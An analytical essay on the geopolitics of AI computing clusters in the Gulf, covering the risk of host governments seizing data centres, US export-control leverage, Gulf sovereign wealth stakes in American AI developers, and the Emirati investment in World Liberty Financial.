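*Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) studied oil takeovers worldwide between 1960 and 2006. Governments were more likely to nationalise when the oil price was high and when political institutions were weak. The economists' VoxEU summary of an earlier version, *High oil prices and the return of resource nationalism*, counts 73 nationalisations up to 2002, most of them in the 1970s. Within individual countries, too, takeovers were more likely when checks on the government had weakened.

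It is not obvious why a high price should lead to a takeover. Private companies usually run oil fields more efficiently, so the government could leave them in place and agree in advance on a tax that rises with the price. The trouble is that no outside court can make a government keep such an agreement. It will keep its word only while it expects to gain by doing so, and in simplified form it nationalises if:

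value of what it can take now > value of the future income it would lose

A temporary jump in the price raises the left side more than the right. Strong institutions help because they make it harder for current leaders to sacrifice later income for quick money.

By this reasoning, 2026 was a tempting year to seize a cluster, because rental prices for recent chips had more than doubled in two years and may well fall again. No parliament in the three petrostates could stop a ruler from doing so. But a government would lose much more by seizing a cluster than it did by seizing an oil field. It could expect decades of production from an oil field, whereas after taking over a cluster it would soon need more chips from the country it had just offended.

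### Why a cluster is not an oil field

Vernon himself allowed that companies could recover their original advantage where an industry's technology became more demanding or its efficient scale grew. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, tested the theory on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. He found that relative bargaining power did shape the outcomes, but that it did not steadily shift to the host country as it had in oil and mining. Where technology kept changing and companies ran their factories as one international network, they lost bargaining power very slowly and could even gain it.

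AI computing changes faster than most of the industries Kobrin studied. A cluster needs spare parts, new software, engineers who know the equipment and, within a few years, replacement chips. *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) puts the life of an AI chip at three to five years and concludes that the threat to refuse future licences is Washington's strongest tool for making a host keep its promises.

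Bargaining power also depends on who paid for the data centre. In Vernon's examples, foreign companies had made investments they could not move, but in Abu Dhabi G42 is funding Stargate UAE. The Emirati side therefore has a large investment that it cannot move and that is of little use without tenants. American tenants could use this to ask for lower rents when their contracts end. The host could look for replacements, but only a short list of companies can bring advanced chips into the country without a licence, because the July 2026 rule limits this access to approved entities, according to Morgan Lewis.

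Ownership may even be moving in the opposite direction from the 1970s, when oil producers bought out foreigners to gain control of a resource they already had, as Saudi Arabia did with Aramco's American shareholders. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, says Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become a US company owned mainly by American investors. G42 may have to sell to foreigners to keep receiving chips, which it cannot supply itself.

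### How fast a cut-off cluster falls behind

Suppose a Gulf state seizes a cluster, or breaks its licence terms, and Washington stops all further deliveries. A rival elsewhere starts with an identical cluster and replaces its chips with the same number of new ones at each generation. The cut-off cluster's capacity, as a share of the rival's, is then:

relative capacity = (1 − d)^t / f^(t/g)

Here t is the years since the last delivery, d is the share of chips that fail each year, f is how many times better each generation is than the one before, and g is the years between generations. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy rate one Nvidia GB200 chip as equal to about 2.5 older H100s, and the two designs came out roughly two years apart. The table uses those figures, adds a more cautious case in which each generation is 1.5 times better, and assumes that 5 percent of chips fail each year and are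 not replaced.

| Years since last delivery | Capacity compared with day one | Compared with the rival, if f = 2.5 | Compared with the rival, if f = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 90% | 36% | 60% |
| 4 | 81% | 13% | 36% |
| 6 | 74% | 5% | 22% |

The decline could be faster, because Nvidia now aims to release a new generation every year and the leading developers add chips as well as replacing them. A host that wants to compete at the frontier therefore has a strong reason to keep Washington satisfied.

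But the second column falls slowly. Old chips do nearly as much work as they did when new, which is enough for a state that wants to transcribe phone calls or search video. Developers also keep finding ways to get more out of the same hardware, so a cut-off cluster might run better models in its fourth year than in its first. Threatening a cut-off is therefore a good way to restrain a government's ambitions in frontier AI, but it does little to stop domestic surveillance.

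The ageing of chips also gives little protection against short, deliberate misuse. With f at 2.5, a seized cluster would still have about 78 percent of its rival's capacity after six months, which is enough time for a frontier training run that takes weeks or months. The risk would be greatest just after a large delivery, particularly if the host expected Washington to refuse the next one anyway.

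It would still need people able to do the training, most of whom work for the tenants. Training one model across several companies' clusters would also be difficult, which is why Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy favour dividing chips among competing firms. They suggest that exporting tens of thousands of chips over two to three years carries a manageable risk, while exporting more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents would put Gulf companies on course for frontier-scale sites. G42's reported share of 100,000 chips a year would pass that level in under two years if all the chips were GB200s.

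### What a tenant could lose in a month

A developer cannot move a gigawatt of computing quickly because, although the chips are portable, the power supply and cooling are not, and few other sites have spare electricity. SemiAnalysis estimates that a developer can earn more than $100 billion a year from a gigawatt. At that rate, a one-month power cut would cost the developer over $8 billion in sales. A host that owned all the chips and rented them out at $4.00 per chip per hour would lose about $1.5 billion in rent. A host that supplied only the building and power would lose roughly $0.26 billion, about a thirtieth of the developer's loss.

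These figures overstate the danger for a developer with spare capacity elsewhere, because it could move its most valuable customers there. They are more realistic for a developer that has put much of its computing in a single country. The abandoned Diffusion Rule addressed this risk by limiting how much of an American cloud company's AI computing could be in any one middle-tier country.

A host can do more harm in the first few weeks of a dispute, but a longer one favours Washington. Neither side is likely to start one lightly. Cutting the power would probably end Gulf hopes of attracting other tenants, and the Gulf monarchies also rely on American forces for protection against Iran.

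The oil embargo of 1973 is the nearest precedent for a host that withholds something its customers need. In October, Arab oil exporters stopped selling oil to the United States because it was resupplying Israel's army, and also cut production. The world price doubled, then rose to four times its original level. The exporters lifted the embargo in March 1974, after US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger had negotiated an Israeli withdrawal from parts of Sinai and secured a promise of talks between Israel and Syria.

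The oil exporters clearly got Washington's attention, but it is less certain how much of the crisis their embargo caused. Resources' *Forty Years Later an Oil Crisis Retrospective* doubts that deliberate shortages were the main cause, and blames some of the queues at American petrol stations on rules that discouraged domestic production. It adds that higher prices pushed the United States to use less energy, which left it less exposed to a repeat. A Gulf state that switched off a cluster could likewise expect its tenants to reduce their exposure by building their next sites elsewhere. The shutdown would also affect the world market less than the embargo did, because the Gulf has a much smaller share of computing than it had of oil.

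### The levers on each side

Four parties can apply pressure, and some of their levers have a much better record than others.

| Who | Lever | Best evidence that it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Refusing or delaying new chips | G42 gave up Chinese suppliers | Installed chips keep running |
| Washington | Restricting the export of models | Anthropic suspended two models in 2026 | Can hit American users too |
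| Host | Cutting power or barring entry | None from the Gulf's data centres; the 1973 embargo is the closest case | Drives tenants away for good |
| Host | Offering military help and investment | The UAE's better export status after the Iran war | Worth less when the war is over |
| Host | Turning to Chinese suppliers | Huawei's cloud in Riyadh gave buyers an alternative | China has few chips to spare |
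| Developers | Cancelling projects and moving work | Oil companies did this in Canada | Weak if most capacity is in one place |
| Beijing | Trade and oil purchases | No clear case involving AI | It needs Gulf oil as well |

Washington's power to cut off access to models is new. In mid-2026 BIS restricted exports of two Anthropic models to every foreign country and every foreign person, according to ArentFox Schiff's *As the (Customs and Trade) World Turns* (2026). Anthropic said it could not limit access to Americans alone and suspended both models completely. BIS eased the restrictions within weeks. The episode shows that Washington can make a model unavailable in Abu Dhabi much faster than it can make a cluster obsolete. Such restrictions would not stop the host from running a model whose weights it had already copied.

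Developers can learn from how earlier foreign investors protected themselves. Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971. As Eden and colleagues recount, the American company Kennecott had built alliances inside and outside the country and received nearly full compensation, while its competitor Anaconda had no local allies and received nothing. In Canada, oil companies defeated a national energy programme by enlisting the US government, moving rigs abroad and cancelling investments. OpenAI has the beginnings of a similar defence in Abu Dhabi, where a seizure would also anger Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. But a computing cluster is harder to move than a rig, so a developer would have to arrange alternatives before a dispute began.

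### G42's break with Chinese suppliers

The clearest case of American leverage began in 2023, when Washington extended its chip controls to the Gulf. G42 wanted the chips, but it used Chinese equipment and held stakes in Chinese firms. By the end of that year it was removing equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and in 2024 it sold those stakes, including one in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42.

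War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) reports that, in return, Microsoft and the US government got G42 to accept an American on its board, deeper audits and Microsoft's Azure as its operating platform. A separate export licence for a site Microsoft runs in the UAE required the company to restrict access by people from embargoed countries or blacklisted organisations. The article recommends contracts that go further and automatically reduce a partner's computing if a banned supplier or person gains access.

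The US government got G42, a foreign company, to change its suppliers, investments and board without a treaty. It succeeded because it was withholding something G42 needed and could not buy elsewhere. It had more leverage in 2023 than it does now, because G42 then had far fewer advanced chips and no exemption from licensing.

It is less clear how fully G42 broke with China. Lawfare reported in 2025 that a new fund had taken control of the Chinese investments, and that Sheikh Tahnoon controlled both the fund and G42. Abu Dhabi's government services platform, TAMM, was still running on the cloud of Tencent, another Chinese company. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *Don’t Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, find it revealing that Beijing did not protest when G42 dropped Huawei, since it usually objects loudly in such cases. Chinese officials may have thought the relationship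 would survive in other forms, or they may equally have decided that a quarrel with an important trading partner was not worth it.

American pressure changed what G42 had in its data centres more than it changed Abu Dhabi's relations with China. That may be enough for export control, since the chips are in G42's buildings. But a condition that binds only G42 is easy to satisfy on paper, because the man who controls G42 also controls other companies.

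### What the UAE gained from the Iran war

The UAE had lobbied for chips for years. The *Jerusalem Post*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Emirati officials went directly to the White House after the American campaign against Iran began in 2026. They pointed to India, which had gained trade benefits after the United States named it a major defence partner in 2016. In July BIS gave the UAE better export status, and experts told the *Journal* that the change in chip access alone could be worth billions of dollars.

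BIS openly linked the upgrade to the war. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* notes that the rule mentions Emirati cooperation against Iran and its regional allies. This is good evidence that a host can turn military help into looser controls.

The case for Gulf leverage is weaker for chips than for the rest of the package, though. In its announcement, BIS attributed the UAE's new status, which covers military goods, satellites and drones, to Emirati support in the war. It tied the licence-free chips to the framework the two governments had signed in May 2025, nine months before the war. The war may have sped up a deal Washington had already partly promised. Emirati investment in American data centres was part of the same bargain, so it is impossible to say how much the military help achieved on its own.

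Qatar's experience is also evidence against the idea that Gulf states simply trade military help for chips. Qatar has long hosted the largest American air base in the Middle East, yet its chip agreement with Washington has a numerical limit, and it did not get the exemptions the UAE did.

When Washington dropped individual approvals for the listed companies, it also gave up some of the protection that oil companies had gained by investing slowly. Factories can make only so many chips a year, so deliveries will still be spread out, but until April 2027 no official has to approve each delivery to G42.

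### The argument over dependence

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned in May 2025 that large Gulf clusters would make America dependent on the region again, as it once was for oil. They argue that the dependence on oil distorted American foreign policy for half a century and made presidents indulge brutal rulers. If the computers that run the most advanced AI were in the Gulf, a future president might hesitate to punish a host country for spying on Americans or helping China, for fear of what would happen to the clusters.

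Besides making the comparison with oil, they argued that American developers were short of chips, so every chip sold to a Gulf company was one that an American company could not use. Reserving Gulf capacity for American firms would not remove the problem, because once one developer had used the cheap energy and capital there, its competitors would feel pressure to follow. They thought warnings about power shortages in the United States were overblown, since easier permits would solve much of the problem and Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway could supply the rest. Just Security adds that the option of building abroad could weaken the pressure on American politicians to make permits easier to get at home.

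The point about energy is the most doubtful. Both men later helped to write *The Compute Coalition*, whose financial model favours the UAE because projects there move fast. If a year's delay costs as much as that model implies, sending a cluster to a safer ally instead of Abu Dhabi could be expensive. The argument about dependence still holds, because a site can be profitable for a developer while leaving the developer's government open to pressure.

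Supporters of the Gulf deals reply that refusal would push the Gulf towards China, and there is some evidence for this. War on the Rocks argues that when the Biden administration added checks on foreign cloud customers, Huawei's data centres in Riyadh became more attractive to Saudi buyers with tight schedules. It found no large shift of customers away from American companies, but says some buyers used the Chinese option to negotiate better terms.

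China's shortage of chips is the main problem with this reply. Just Security cited estimates in mid-2025 that Huawei's manufacturer would make about 400,000 AI chips that year, fewer than China itself needed. The UAE's reported quota under the American deal was 500,000 a year, and Nvidia's chips were better, so the UAE would have been worse off even if Huawei had sent it every chip it made. The first announced deployment of Huawei's AI chips outside China, in Malaysia, involved only 3,000. Chinese output has probably grown since then, and if China becomes a large exporter, the argument for refusing or delaying sales will be weaker than it was in 2025.

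Even a few thousand Chinese chips could run trained models for ministries and the police, and each system running on them would make it a little easier for a Gulf government to resist American demands. The threat to buy Chinese chips can also work when it is partly a bluff, if officials in Washington believe it.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would let American companies build some data centres in the Gulf with local partners such as G42, but would keep the largest and most advanced sites out of the region and hold Emirati companies about a generation behind the frontier. The Gulf states would then have a good reason not to turn to China, and American developers could keep operating if a host cut them off. American policy has since moved the other way. According to The Jerusalem Post, the July 2026 rule removed limits on American companies that have planned data centres in the UAE, such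 as Microsoft and OpenAI, so developers now largely decide for themselves how much of their computing to put there.

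## What Gulf sovereign wealth buys from AI companies and in Washington

Some shareholders in the American developers have an interest in how much computing goes to the Gulf. Abu Dhabi's fund MGX owns part of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and state investors from Qatar and Saudi Arabia have also bought into at least one of the three. Emirati money has also gone into a cryptocurrency company linked to the American president's family. If these investments bring influence, a developer may hesitate to complain about the Gulf state that hosts its computing, and officials in Washington may hesitate to enforce a licence.

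### Who owns what

Of the Gulf's sovereign funds, MGX has bought the most from AI companies. Abu Dhabi conceived it in 2023, shortly after ChatGPT's launch, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). MGX plans to spend $10 billion a year on AI, according to The Circuit's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX envisions $10 billion in annual spending on AI* (2026). Semafor reports that MGX sees no conflict in backing three competitors, because it thinks OpenAI is strongest with consumers and Anthropic with businesses.

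The table lists the main investments in these developers that were public by early December 2026. No Gulf fund is known to have a board seat at any of them.

| Investor | Developer | What it bought | Size of stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | OpenAI | Shares in several rounds since October 2024; co-led the $122bn round | Not public |
| MGX | Anthropic | Co-led a $30bn round, joined a $65bn round, bought more in the IPO | Probably 1 to 2.5% |
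| MGX | xAI, now part of SpaceX | Shares in at least two rounds | Not public |
| Mubadala | Anthropic | Much of the stake that the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX sold in 2024 | Not public |
| Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) | Anthropic | Shares in three rounds since September 2025 | Not public |
| QIA | xAI | Shares in at least two rounds since December 2024 | Not public |
| Humain | xAI | $3bn of shares in early 2026 | About 0.25% of SpaceX after the merger |

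The estimate for MGX's stake in Anthropic comes from its profit. An MGX spokesperson said that the shares showed an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at the end of Anthropic's first day of trading in November, according to Varghese (2026), in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*. Ignoring the new shares that Anthropic has issued over time:

stake ≈ gain / (Anthropic's value now − its value when MGX bought)

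Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion that day. MGX's gain implies a stake of about 1.5 percent if it bought all its shares in the February 2026 round, at a valuation of $380 billion, or about 2.5 percent if it bought them all in the next round, at $965 billion. Even if it had paid almost nothing, it would need a stake of 1.1 percent to have gained that much. Any shares it bought in the IPO could make the stake larger, because they had added little to the gain by then.

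Just before the February round, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX was discussing investing hundreds of millions of dollars. At that round's price, even a $1 billion investment would have gained only about $3.6 billion by November, so MGX must have invested far more than Bloomberg's sources expected or own older, cheaper shares.

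Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, QIA, manages more than $580 billion and has joined each of Anthropic's last three private rounds, according to Zawya. Saudi Arabia's position is smaller and less direct. Humain called itself a "significant" minority shareholder in xAI before its shares were converted into SpaceX shares, Fortune (2026) reported. The merger valued xAI at about $250 billion and SpaceX at about $1 trillion, so Humain's stake of about 1.2 percent in xAI became a much smaller percentage stake in SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

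Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) is not publicly known to hold shares in OpenAI or Anthropic directly. CNBC reported in 2024 that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers for FTX's stake in the company on national security grounds. But a PIF subsidiary, Sanabil, has backed venture firms including Coatue, according to Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026). Coatue, an American manager, co-led Anthropic's $65 billion round, so some Saudi state money may have reached Anthropic through it. An investor in such a fund normally has no say over the companies the manager picks.

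MGX also invests in data centers. It joined Nvidia, Microsoft, BlackRock and xAI in a $40 billion purchase of the American company Aligned Data Centers, and it is planning up to 3 gigawatts of capacity in France with the AI developer Mistral and a French state bank. Its first fund owns shares in both OpenAI and Khazna, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target*. OpenAI is a tenant of the Abu Dhabi campus, and Khazna provides the campus's infrastructure.

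### Votes in Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX

A Gulf fund could not change Anthropic's policy by voting its shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company went public, a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of the directors. The seven founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on other matters. Ordinary shareholders divide the remaining 49.9 percent, however many shares they own.

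If MGX owned 2 percent of Anthropic, all of it in voting shares, it would have about 1.5 percent of the votes. About a third of the company's shares, held by Amazon, Google and a charitable fund, have no votes, which gives each voting share more weight, but the founders' special share carries half the voting power. Amazon and Google could not outvote the founders either. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that both were due to have large economic stakes after the IPO but generally no votes.

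The arrangement has an unusual exception for when the founders cannot reach a majority among themselves. Their special share then votes in the same proportions as the ordinary shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Ordinary shareholders would decide the matter, and a 2 percent stake would carry about 3 percent of the vote. That could matter in a very close contest, but the founders could still vote their own ordinary shares.

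Investors would also find it hard to influence the other two developers by voting their shares. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Elon Musk holds most of the votes in SpaceX.

Emirati investors do take board seats when they buy larger stakes. MGX, for example, got one of seven seats with its 15 percent of TikTok's American business. Their passive role at the AI developers therefore reflects what the developers were willing to sell, and probably also what American law encourages the investors to accept.

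### Information and the American screening committee

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases that could threaten national security. It can impose conditions on a deal or ask the president to block it. CFIUS does not consider a foreign investor to have gained control if it buys 10 percent or less of a company's voting shares and intends to remain passive.

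Smaller stakes can still come under review if the company handles sensitive technology or personal data and the investor gets a board or observer seat, access to non-public technical information, or a say in decisions about the technology. A fund that gives up all of these rights can usually invest without a review. The rules therefore encourage Gulf funds to accept terms that a cautious developer would want anyway.

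They are less concerned with financial information. Large investors in private companies often receive regular accounts and forecasts, which can be valuable to a landlord. If MGX learned from OpenAI's forecasts how badly OpenAI needed computing next year and told G42, that would help G42 decide what rent to ask. MGX and G42 share a chairman, and Semafor reports that G42 executives sit on MGX's board. There is no public evidence that MGX has passed on such information.

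Developers have their own reasons to restrict such information. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said under oath in 2025 that investors with access to OpenAI's confidential information would lose it if they made non-passive investments in competitors. An investor with small stakes in Anthropic and xAI might still qualify as passive. Anthropic's IPO should reduce the problem at that company, because listed companies have to publish their accounts.

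CFIUS can miss an investor's influence because its test for passivity examines legal rights and largely ignores how much the company depends on the investor's money. The chipmaker Cerebras is an example. G42 agreed to buy Cerebras shares in 2024, and the two companies responded to the security review by making the shares non-voting. CFIUS cleared the investment in March 2025. But G42 was also Cerebras's main customer and provided 87 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2024. A company that depends so heavily on one customer has to listen to it, even if the customer's shares carry no votes.

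### Amodei's memo and the next funding round

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worried about this kind of dependence in a July 2025 message to employees, which *WIRED* obtained. He wrote that Anthropic planned to seek Gulf investment and that this would probably enrich "dictators". He was not happy about it, but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and thought staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without some of it.

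Amodei distinguished between selling shares and building data centres. Anthropic had opposed large training clusters in the Gulf because they could give authoritarian governments control of a powerful technology, which shares with no special rights would not do. But he saw a risk that investors would gain "soft power" through an implicit promise to invest again, which could make their later requests harder to refuse. His answer was to find out how much money was available without concessions and then refuse to make any.

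Later events fit Amodei's plan fairly well. QIA invested two months later and MGX co-led a round the following February, and neither is known to have received a board seat or a promise to build in the Gulf. Amodei also continued to discuss the danger in public. In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that undemocratic governments could seize large data centres on their territory, though he was less worried about this than about China. The warning was milder than Anthropic's earlier opposition to Gulf clusters. QIA's money may partly explain the change, but so may Washington's earlier approval of the clusters.

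An investor's soft power depends on how easily the company could replace it. By November 2026, Anthropic could replace any Gulf fund without much trouble. Investors ordered nearly seven times the shares on offer in its IPO, according to Gulf News. MGX's entire planned annual budget of $10 billion would have covered less than a sixth of Anthropic's last private round.

OpenAI may be more exposed. Phenomenal World cites reports that Altman had been trying since early 2026 to raise $50 billion or more from the Gulf's largest funds. In November, regional funds were reportedly discussing whether to join another round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). If OpenAI had a dispute with G42 over server access during such talks, OpenAI's managers would have an obvious reason to settle it quietly.

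Investors can also gain influence through contract terms. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement, published with Anthropic's filing, that lets Google tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, charges 9 percent interest on notes that cover the rent, and 13 percent on those issued while Anthropic is in breach of certain terms. Such conditions can affect a company's decisions more than holding a few percent of its votes would. No such terms between Gulf funds and the three developers are publicly known, but a private developer would have no duty to publish them.

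### Money that comes with customers and sites

Abu Dhabi can offer a developer customers as well as investment. In November 2026, Altman signed four agreements there, covering uses of AI from government permits to Mubadala's investment work, according to *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026). These agreements make the emirate's institutions OpenAI's customers as well as its landlords and shareholders.

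Each of these deals can make commercial sense. OpenAI wants customers, and a fund that owns OpenAI shares benefits if Abu Dhabi's ministries buy OpenAI's products. The danger comes from the connections between the deals. A developer that refused to let a security agency use its model might expect to lose only that contract, but a government with several ties to the developer could respond by delaying a building permit or staying out of the next funding round. The government would not need to threaten this, because the developer's managers could foresee it.

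Humain's deal with xAI is similar. Humain invested $3 billion in xAI a few months after the two companies announced a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia. Nobody has shown that one was a condition of the other. If it was, it is hard to tell whether the shares or the rent were fairly priced, because Humain paid xAI for the shares and will get some of that money back as rent.

This channel is probably stronger than the others, but it also works in the developer's favour. Abu Dhabi's own services would suffer if OpenAI withdrew, and MGX would lose money if a dispute reduced OpenAI's value. A state with $20 billion of profit in Anthropic has a similar reason not to damage it. The shares would deter the host from an open quarrel more than from a discreet request for special treatment.

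### How much the funds disclose

In 2008, sovereign wealth funds and the International Monetary Fund agreed on the Santiago Principles, a voluntary code of 24 practices. ADIA, Abu Dhabi's main sovereign wealth fund, helped lead the drafting. Under one principle, funds should invest for financial return and disclose any other considerations that guide their investments. Nobody enforces the code, and each fund assesses its own compliance.

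The funds differ a good deal in what they publish:

| Fund | What outsiders can read | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| PIF | Annual reports and audited accounts | The reasons for most large decisions |
| Mubadala | Annual reviews and audited accounts | Terms of individual investments |
| ADIA | Long-term returns and ranges for each type of asset | Its total size and a full list of holdings |
| QIA | Announcements of selected deals | Full public accounts |
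| MGX | Announcements of deals and board meetings | Accounts, stake sizes and investors' terms |

PIF and Mubadala both sell bonds to outside investors, who want to see accounts before they lend. Saudi Aramco followed the same pattern in 2019, which suggests that borrowing does more for disclosure than the Santiago Principles do. MGX could also disclose more as it takes outside money. *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that its first fund raised $49 billion and attracted investors from North America, Asia and Europe as well as the Gulf. But a private fund can report to its investors without publishing anything.

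The funds' independent scores have changed quickly. A scoreboard from the Peterson Institute for International Economics, an American think tank, covered practices in 2019 and put Mubadala ahead of ADIA, and both ahead of QIA and PIF. In 2025 the research firm Global SWF gave PIF full marks on a different test, which has 25 questions about governance, sustainability and resilience. Part of that rise is real, because PIF now publishes much more, but part may come from managers learning which questions to answer.

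A high governance score does not mean that a fund will give its records to foreign legislators. In 2023, a Senate subcommittee asked for records of PIF's plans in professional golf. PIF, which later got full marks for its governance, declined to cooperate fully and used Saudi courts to keep information from the Senate. Its American consultants told senators that their own staff in Saudi Arabia could face prison if they handed over documents. A senator who wanted PIF's or Humain's records on AI could expect the same difficulty.

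### Research on whether the funds seek profit or power

Studies of sovereign wealth funds do not support explaining their investments by political motives alone or commercial motives alone. In a 2009 OECD paper, Rolando Avendaño and Javier Santiso compared the funds' shareholdings with those of mutual funds and found little sign that politics determined where the sovereign funds invested. Like most fund managers, the sovereign funds wanted large, well-known companies.

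Shai Bernstein, Josh Lerner and Antoinette Schoar found a larger role for politics in *The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (2013). Funds with politicians in their governance were more likely to invest at home. They also tended to buy into industries whose valuations then fell, while funds that used outside managers did better. MGX has a politician as chairman and bought into an industry whose prices were already very high. It has done extremely well so far, but its gain is unrealised and depends on a volatile share price, so the final result could be different.

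April Knill, Bong-Soo Lee and Nathan Mauck reported in 2012 that sovereign funds were more likely to invest in countries with which their governments had weaker political relations. One possible reason is that governments use investments to improve difficult relationships.

Kyle Hatton and Katharina Pistor argue in *Maximizing Autonomy in the Shadow of Great Powers* (2011) that sovereign funds serve the ruling elites who control them by protecting those elites from threats at home and from more powerful states. Money held abroad can pay for public spending in a crisis, and it gives the great power where it is invested a reason to value the relationship. On this account, a fund can seek good returns and still have a political purpose, because a larger fund offers more protection.

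The theory explains why the funds accept passive terms. In November 2007, ADIA invested $7.5 billion in the American bank Citigroup, which badly needed capital, and agreed not to seek a role in its management. Demanding a board seat would have alarmed the US government, whose goodwill mattered most. ADIA still tried to recover its losses when Citigroup's shares collapsed, bringing a claim for more than $4 billion, which it lost.

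Hatton and Pistor's account fits the fourth prediction from rentier theory, that a Gulf host will spend on protection abroad. But motive is hard to establish, both for that prediction in general and for the AI investments. The Circuit describes MGX as helping the UAE turn oil wealth into global technological influence, while the fund's spokespeople emphasise its returns, and both can be true. An investment made on poor commercial terms with a politically important seller would be better evidence of a political motive.

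### The stake in World Liberty Financial

Donald Trump and his sons launched World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company, in September 2024 with the property developer Steve Witkoff and his sons. Trump chose Witkoff as his Middle East envoy that November. According to Senate Banking Democrats, who rely largely on a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, Witkoff then travelled to the UAE and met Sheikh Tahnoon. About a week later, companies linked to the sheikh were formed in Delaware and Abu Dhabi. On 16 January 2025, four days before Trump's inauguration, the companies agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty for $500 million.

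That price valued a company about four months old at roughly $1 billion. At least $187 million reportedly went straight to Trump family companies, and at least $31 million to the Witkoff family. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel, Martin Edelman, joined World Liberty's board. A third G42 executive became World Liberty's chief strategic adviser while keeping his job at G42. The public learned about the purchase only a year later, from the *Journal*.

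MGX brought World Liberty a second benefit in May 2025, when it used USD1, a stablecoin that World Liberty had just launched, to pay for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a dollar. The issuer takes a dollar for each token, invests it in safe assets such as government debt, and keeps the interest. At 4 percent, $2 billion earns $80 million a year, of which the Trump family could receive about $30 million, according to a Bloomberg estimate that the Senate Democrats cite.

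MGX paid Binance the $2 billion in World Liberty's tokens, which Binance could exchange for dollars at any time. World Liberty earned interest only while somebody held the tokens, so Phenomenal World overstates the benefit when it describes the $2 billion as money that MGX committed to World Liberty. Binance still held more than $2 billion worth in July 2025. Richard Teng, one of Binance's two chief executives, has said that MGX chose the coin, but once the payment was complete, Binance decided whether World Liberty's income continued. At the time, Binance's founder was seeking a pardon from Trump.

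### The decisions that followed

Senate Banking Democrats list ten developments since the purchase that they say helped the UAE. Most were decisions by the administration, but the list also includes G42's announcement that it was joining an American programme on chip security. The table shows the most important decisions, along with the better export status that came later, in July 2026. Each had at least one possible explanation that did not involve World Liberty.

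| Date | Decision | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | CFIUS clears G42's investment in Cerebras | G42 had accepted non-voting shares |
| May 2025 | The Treasury plans a faster review for known foreign investors | Trump had promised this to investors from allied countries in February |
| May 2025 | Commerce withdraws the Diffusion Rule | Chip companies and several other governments also opposed it |
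| May 2025 | A preliminary deal allows large chip exports to the UAE | The UAE promised investment in the United States |
| May 2025 | The Securities and Exchange Commission drops its case against Binance | It also dropped cases against other crypto companies |
| October 2025 | Trump pardons Binance's founder | Trump had courted the whole crypto industry |
| November 2025 | Commerce authorises chips for G42 | Saudi Arabia's Humain got the same number |
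| July 2026 | The UAE gets better export status | It supported the American campaign against Iran |

The order of events is well documented, but proving an exchange would require evidence that somebody offered the money in return for a decision, or that an official made the decision because of the money. The *New York Times* investigated the stablecoin and chip deals in 2025 and found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one for the other, though it did not yet know about the 49 percent stake. The Senate Democrats themselves write that the events "raise the possibility" of a scheme.

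The White House has denied any conflict of interest and says that Trump's children manage his businesses. Trump told reporters in February 2026 that he did not know about the investment and that his sons were handling the company. World Liberty said that neither Trump nor Witkoff had been involved in the deal. Even if Trump did not negotiate the sale, he could still have learned who had bought half of the family company, especially when the buyer visited the White House to ask for chips.

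Comparing the UAE with its neighbours helps only a little in judging whether the Emirati stake in World Liberty influenced US export decisions. Humain got the same authorisation as G42 in November 2025 although no Saudi stake in World Liberty is publicly known, which suggests that G42 would have received those chips without the Emirati stake. But the Trump family's property company has lent its name to projects in Saudi Arabia and Qatar, and Qatar gave the US government a jet for the president's use, so neither country is a clean comparison. In July 2026 only the UAE received the better export status. It was also the Gulf state that BIS praised for its help in the war, so either the stake or that help could explain the decision.

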